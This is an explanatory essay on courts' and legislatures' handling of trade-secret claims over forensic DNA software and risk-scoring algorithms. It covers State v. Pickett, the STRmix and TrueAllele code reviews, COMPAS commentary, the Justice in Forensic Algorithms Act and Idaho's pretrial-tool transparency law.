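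These descriptions come from the program's critics, and the harm depends on how many ratios the function changed and by how much. Retiring a program is not an admission that its past results were wrong. But if the critics are right that the code departed from the published method, the studies could not show that the program the laboratory used was reliable. Outsiders found the function only because a court let them see the code.

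### The claim of commercial ruin

Perlin had told the judge in Robinson's case that disclosure could put him out of business. But Wexler pointed out in the Washington Monthly that STRmix claimed 54 percent of the US market even though its policy was to show defendants its code under a protective order. Buckleton told her that the business depended more on training and support than on the code. He accepted that leaks might happen and said the company would live with the consequences.

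The comparison is imperfect because public forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia developed STRmix, and they could probably survive a leak more easily than a private company. But openness also helped STRmix in court. According to STRmix, a California appeal court rejected a complaint that the program was a "black box", noting that defendants could obtain the code under a non-disclosure agreement.

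Some disputes over access still went to court despite the policy. In San Diego, a trial judge ordered that Florencio Dominguez be given STRmix's code, user manual and validation records, and prosecutors asked a higher court to overturn the order, according to the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*.

Cybergenetics has since changed its position and now says it provides "confidential access to computer source code", subject to its access policies. Defense lawyers in a recent federal case acknowledged that the company had already let defense experts review the code, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. The company is still in business despite this limited disclosure.

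### *State v. Pickett*

By the time Corey Pickett's case reached the New Jersey appeals court, the two sides were arguing mainly about the terms on which the defense could examine TrueAllele's source code. In April 2017, police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett nearby, and DNA analysis using TrueAllele later linked him to a revolver and a ski mask found along his route.

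Cybergenetics offered to let a defense expert inspect the code under supervision and constant video recording. The expert could take notes only by hand, could not run the code, and would have to accept an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Adams, whom the defense had hired, doubted that any expert would agree to these terms. The defense proposed an order that would exclude anyone with an interest in competing software and keep the code on a stand-alone computer, but let the expert copy relevant lines for his report.

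The trial judge refused to order disclosure in June 2020. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division reversed in February 2021, writing that "Hiding the source code is not the answer." It held that a defendant who shows a particularized need may see the code and development records of novel DNA software, under a protective order, to challenge the software's reliability before trial. Judges must consider how specific the request is, whether expert testimony supports it and how to protect the company's property.

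This is close to Wexler's remedy, but it still requires defendants to show need, a requirement she wanted legislatures to remove. Pickett met it with a detailed declaration from Adams about how software defects could alter the ratio, whereas Johnson's lawyer had submitted nothing similar. New Jersey also gives criminal defendants unusually broad access to evidence. Preparation and local law therefore help explain the different outcomes, along with the judges' views on trade secrets.

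One of the court's examples now looks less reliable, though this does not affect the New York City example. The court wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix in 2015 after the developers were forced to reveal its code. Heimdahl and Matthews had told the court that one coding mistake affected 60 cases and required new ratios in 24, apparently the same Australian episode that Wexler had cited in her 2015 letter. STRmix (2021) responded within two weeks that some statements about it in the *Pickett* briefs were incorrect. Heimdahl's testimony in *Caneiro* showed that he had relied on newspaper reports, and the judge found his account of the recalculated ratios inaccurate. Pickett's prosecutors also asked the appeal court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

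### What the reviewers found

*Caneiro* gives the fullest account of defense experts' access to the code. Prosecutors charged Paul Caneiro with murdering a family of four in 2018 and wanted to use STRmix results at his trial. Adams spent three days reviewing the code in November 2022 but could not build a working copy of the program. The judge found that Adams had not asked the developers for help, and Adams could not identify a specific fault that made the program unreliable.

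Paul Martin, a computer scientist who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, examined two versions of STRmix and considered each professional and well written. He had concerns about the older one, which lacked a safeguard against errors with very large numbers and seemed to have been tested too little. But his review was limited, and nobody had hired him to look for bugs. In March 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge ruled that the STRmix evidence was admissible.

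Two partial reviews cannot rule out serious errors in the code. But they are evidence that disclosure can help the prosecution, because the judge could point out that the experts had seen the code and had not proved it unreliable.

Adams also suggested that he had seen serious flaws while reviewing STRmix in the past, but said that protective orders and non-disclosure agreements prevented him from describing them. The Superior Court of New Jersey judge gave this claim little weight because Adams had not reproduced the flaws. If Adams was right, though, the orders and agreements had kept later defendants from using earlier defendants' findings.

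### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

Courts have continued to admit TrueAllele. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings in the program's favor and nine appeals that all upheld its reliability, including one decided by the Louisiana Supreme Court in 2025. The list of appeals leaves out *Pickett*, which concerned access to the code and did not decide whether the program was reliable.

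In March 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, upheld the use of TrueAllele against Hunter Anderson. He argued that he should have been given the source code so he could test the program independently. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this argument, pointing to existing independent testing and citing 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and a false-positive rate of 0.005%.

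The court also noted that five unaffiliated programs had produced a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. This is better evidence for Anderson's result than a general validation study, because a coding error in TrueAllele would be unlikely to appear in five other programs. But this kind of comparison would not help a defendant whose sample had been analyzed only with TrueAllele, and Thompson's case shows that two programs can produce enormously different results for the same item.

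Perlin wrote in 2017 that all courts had "ultimately ruled" that the law did not require disclosure of TrueAllele's code. That may have been true then, since the appeal court had reversed the order in Chubbs's favor, but it no longer is. A judge in Fairfax County, Virginia, ordered Cybergenetics to provide the code in the prosecution of Clark Watson, although the company asked the judge to reconsider. *Pickett* then gave defendants in New Jersey a right to the code if they can show a need for it. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind New Jersey's state courts on state law, so a defendant there may have a better chance of seeing the code in state court than in federal court.

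## How readers, scholars and lawmakers responded

When Wexler's articles appeared, the public argument about COMPAS was mainly about race. In 2016 ProPublica had reported that the scores overstated the risk that black defendants would reoffend and understated it for white defendants, according to Ellora Israni's summary in The New York Times, *When an Algorithm Helps Send You to Prison* (2017). Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica was concerned with errors across large groups, while Wexler asked whether one person could find out how a program had scored him and contest the result. Publishing a formula would not necessarily remove racial bias, and Rodríguez could still have received a bad score because of a wrong answer even if the formula treated black and white prisoners alike.

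### Reprints and commentary

There is little direct evidence of what readers thought of the articles or whether they were persuaded, though two of the articles were shared outside the publications that first ran them. Chance, a magazine of the American Statistical Association, reprinted the Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence*. The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that supports prisons and jails, listed the New York Times op-ed on its website, with a notice that such links are not endorsements.

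Dan Hirschman, a sociologist at Brown University, responded in The Society Pages' *Algorithms replace your biases with someone else's* (2017). He thought the problems of secrecy were obvious and massive, but question 19 struck him more. Tools like COMPAS are promoted mainly as a way to remove subjective judgment, yet this question let a staff member's opinion count heavily toward the score. Hirschman compared it to child welfare systems in which case workers answer subjective questions about parents to produce a seemingly objective score.

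Hirschman gave three more COMPAS questions as examples, but only one, on whether the evaluator suspects gang membership, asks for an opinion, as question 19 does. The others ask people about crime victims among their friends and family and how often they run short of money. He also noted that criminal justice has used prediction formulas since the early twentieth century, and that scholars often published the early ones. This history supports Wexler's emphasis on ownership because it suggests that secrecy came with commercial sale and isn't necessary for scoring people.

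Researchers have cited the articles too, including Rudin, Wang and Coker.

### Two more opinion pieces in the Times

Israni, a former software engineer, wrote about the *Loomis* case in October 2017. Like Wexler, she objected that outsiders could not see how COMPAS worked. She also argued that programs reproduce the biases in their data and that a computer cannot take account of a defendant's troubled childhood or disability. Both objections would apply even to a published formula, so a protective order would not resolve them. Israni also wrote that the Supreme Court had "effectively condoned" the algorithm by declining to hear the case, which reads too much into an unexplained refusal.

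Israni saw potential in open tools such as the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. A published report explained how it worked, so experts could confirm that it did not consider race, gender or stand-ins for them such as ZIP codes.

That December the Times published *Even Imperfect Algorithms Can Improve the Criminal Justice System*, a defense of such tools by Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón. It compared algorithms with the judges who would otherwise decide alone. In New York City, the strictest judges were more than twice as likely to demand bail as the most lenient. In a Virginia experiment, randomly selected agencies used a risk algorithm, and nearly twice as many defendants went free before trial with no increase in pretrial crime. New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by 16 percent in the year it adopted algorithmic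 tools, but this is weaker evidence than the Virginia experiment because the state was reforming its whole bail system at the time.

This conflicts with Wexler's op-ed in two places. She wrote that aspects of automation were "making the justice system less fair for criminal defendants", while the Virginia experiment suggests that an algorithm kept many defendants out of jail. She also called private ownership the root of the problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues blamed poor design, bad data and poor policy, all of which can occur with a government-owned tool. One of their examples was a formula that overstates women's risk because it doesn't distinguish them from men. Israni, by contrast, treated gender as a factor that no formula should use.

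Wexler and the respondents do not disagree about whether to use algorithms, because Wexler never called for a ban. The respondents did not defend secrecy either, and conceded that some popular algorithms were "proprietary and opaque", which prevented independent evaluation. Their evidence concerns average results in bail decisions and in the supervision of people on probation and parole. A tool can improve on judges across thousands of cases and still be wrong about a particular prisoner, who then needs a way to show the error.

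### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

As a fallback, Wexler asked legislatures to limit trade secret protection in criminal cases to protective orders. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, has introduced a bill on the subject three times.

Under the *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2019*, "trade secrets protections" would not apply in a criminal case to evidence that the defendant could otherwise obtain. A court might have read "protections" to include protective orders, a reading that would have gone further than Wexler wanted. The bill also entitled defendants to a copy of the software that they could run. It did not mention source code, although Takano's office announced in *Rep. Takano Introduces the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act* (2019) that the bill would ensure access to the code.

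The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021*, which Takano introduced with Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania, fixed both problems. It reads, "There shall be no trade secret evidentiary privilege to withhold relevant evidence" in federal criminal proceedings. It keeps the ordinary rules of evidence and procedure, which already allow protective orders. This is almost exactly what Wexler asked for, and she cited the provision in testimony as a model for the reform (Wexler 2022). The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* repeats the wording.

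The later versions also give defendants much that Wexler had not asked for in 2017. Defendants facing results from forensic software would get its source code and a working copy, without first having to show that they need them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set testing standards and publish test results. To justify the testing, Takano's office had cited a New York case in which two DNA programs gave conflicting results on whether a sample matched the suspect.

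The automatic right to source code could matter more than abolishing the trade secret privilege. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. They note that companies resist such requests by invoking trade secrecy and by arguing that the other side has not shown why it needs the material. Abolishing the privilege would remove the secrecy argument, but a judge could still decide that published descriptions and the developer's own studies were enough without the code.

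One condition in all three versions fits poorly with Wexler's argument. Software results would be admissible only if the developer waived all legal claims against the defense over its analysis or testing of the program. Part of Wexler's answer to the worry about leaks was that companies could sue anyone who stole their secrets. A court might hold that the waiver covers testing but not theft, and it could still punish a breach of a protective order, but companies would have reason to worry about the wording.

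Cybergenetics opposed the bill from the start, arguing in its *H.R. 4368* comparison that the 2019 version would reduce innovation and that defendants could already see the source code of DNA software if they kept it confidential. But access on a company's terms is weaker than a right to access, as Corey Pickett's lawyers found.

None of the three versions of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act got out of committee. LegiScan lists the 2019 bill as dead (*Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2019*, 2019) and the 2021 bill as having died in committee. Takano's office said the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Legal Aid Society, where Wexler used to work, supported the 2024 version (*Black Box Algorithms' Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill*, 2024). Congress Docket shows no action on that version after the day it was introduced (*Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*,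 2024), and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Takano does not appear to have reintroduced it.

Even if Congress had passed the bill, its ban on the privilege would have covered only federal courts. Chubbs, Johnson, Robinson and Pickett all faced charges in state courts.

Takano's announcements of the 2019 and 2024 bills do not mention Wexler, so they are no evidence that her articles prompted the legislation. However, Rodríguez, the main subject of her articles, may have helped promote it. Governing's *Courtroom Algorithms Must Have Transparent Decision Making* reports on a panel where Takano spoke for his bill and a former prisoner, apparently Rodríguez, described his experience with COMPAS. The man said he had found work within two weeks of leaving prison and had since received five promotions.

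### Idaho's law on pretrial scores

The clearest evidence that Wexler influenced legislation comes from Idaho and concerns her law review article, not the June pieces. In *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019), Greg Chaney, a Republican member of the Idaho House, credited the article and said he had based his bill partly on her suggestions. However, he misdescribed the Pennsylvania death penalty case, writing that an algorithm had assessed the defendant at sentencing, when the case concerned DNA software used as evidence of guilt.

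Chaney also drew on sources other than Wexler. In another op-ed, *Predictive Algorithms in the Justice System Must Have Aggressive Oversight*, he relied on ProPublica's findings about race and did not mention her. His original bill would have required proof that a pretrial tool was free of bias before anyone used it. This requirement met the most resistance, because the tools' users more or less admitted that the tools could not satisfy it. Legislators dropped it and kept the part on transparency.

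The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) lets the public inspect all the documents, data and records that a builder used to make or validate a pretrial risk assessment tool. If a court considers someone's score, that person may review all the calculations and data behind it. Builders and users cannot invoke trade secrecy to block discovery of this public material in criminal or civil cases. The bill passed the House by 66 votes to 2 and the Senate by 33 to 0. The governor signed it on 28 March 2019, according to Plural Policy's *H 118* (2019), and Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* shows it still in force in 2026. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) calls it the first state law of its kind.

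For pretrial scores, this is more than Wexler requested. Chaney thought that a protective order in the Chubbs case "would have made sense", but he wanted university researchers to be able to check the tools, which requires publication. The law does not cover DNA software, sentencing scores or parole, so it would not have helped anyone in Wexler's main cases. It is also arguable whether the law covers source code, which Chaney had wanted to open but the final text does not mention.

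The right to review one's own calculation is the part closest to what Rodríguez lacked. It would have let him see how question 19 affected his score without collecting other prisoners' forms.

Chaney had expected the tools' owners to fight him, but John Arnold, whose foundation had built the Public Safety Assessment, supported the bill. Israni had held up that tool as a model of openness, but Chaney complained that Arnold's organization had disclosed the factors and withheld the underlying data. Arnold, who did not depend on selling the tool, partly conceded the companies' argument about innovation, warning that private companies might leave the field if they could not protect their intellectual property. He suggested that philanthropies build the tools instead.

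### The proposed federal evidence rule

Federal judges have considered a rule that bears on access less directly. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers a computer's output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output was reliable. An early draft of the explanatory note included bracketed wording about "ensuring" that opponents and independent researchers had sufficient access to the program (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2024). Under the revised draft, a judge would only consider whether they had access, for example through research licenses (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

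The rule would not entitle a defendant to see any software. It could still put pressure on a company that keeps its software secret, because a judge might exclude results that nobody independent had been able to examine. But an expert usually presents DNA results to the jury, and the existing rule on expert testimony would still apply in those cases.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed for now and planned to consult technology experts in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. Wexler does not appear to have commented publicly on the proposal.

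### The finished law review article

The Stanford Law Review published the final version of *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* in 2018. Wexler had called a criminal trade secret privilege harmful, ahistorical and unnecessary in the abstract of her February 2017 draft. She kept those claims in the published abstract and added that the privilege protects secrets more strongly than trade secret law does. Trade secret law penalizes people who steal or leak a secret, but the privilege can keep the secret even from a defense lawyer who would not steal or leak it.

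Wexler questions how settled the trade secret privilege was even in civil cases. She cites the legal scholar Kenneth Graham, who observed that mid-twentieth-century authorities seemed to think that no such privilege existed and that judges simply had discretion to prevent undue disclosure. But she also counts at least 21 states that have since written the privilege into their evidence rules. The history helps defendants less in those states, because a judge cannot ignore a statute on the ground that earlier lawyers doubted the privilege.

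Her examples also cover more stages of a case. In a federal case in Texas, the government cited trade secrecy to withhold details of software for investigating cybercrime. The defense needed those details to argue that the search was unconstitutional. Few criminal cases go to trial, but privileges also apply in hearings before trial and after conviction. She points out that the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* excused the secrecy partly because the sentencing judge could not see the formula either. The judge and the defendant were therefore on equal terms, but neither could check the formula for mistakes.

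Besides appealing to legislatures, the article asks courts to refuse to extend the trade secret privilege from civil to criminal cases, which they could do without a new law wherever no statute prevents it. Wexler compares trade secrets to witnesses' medical records, whose use and distribution courts can limit with protective orders. The comparison is good in that a leaked medical record can hurt someone who, unlike a software company, never chose to be involved. But many states also have a privilege for what patients tell their doctors, so medical information sometimes gets the protection she would deny to trade secrets.
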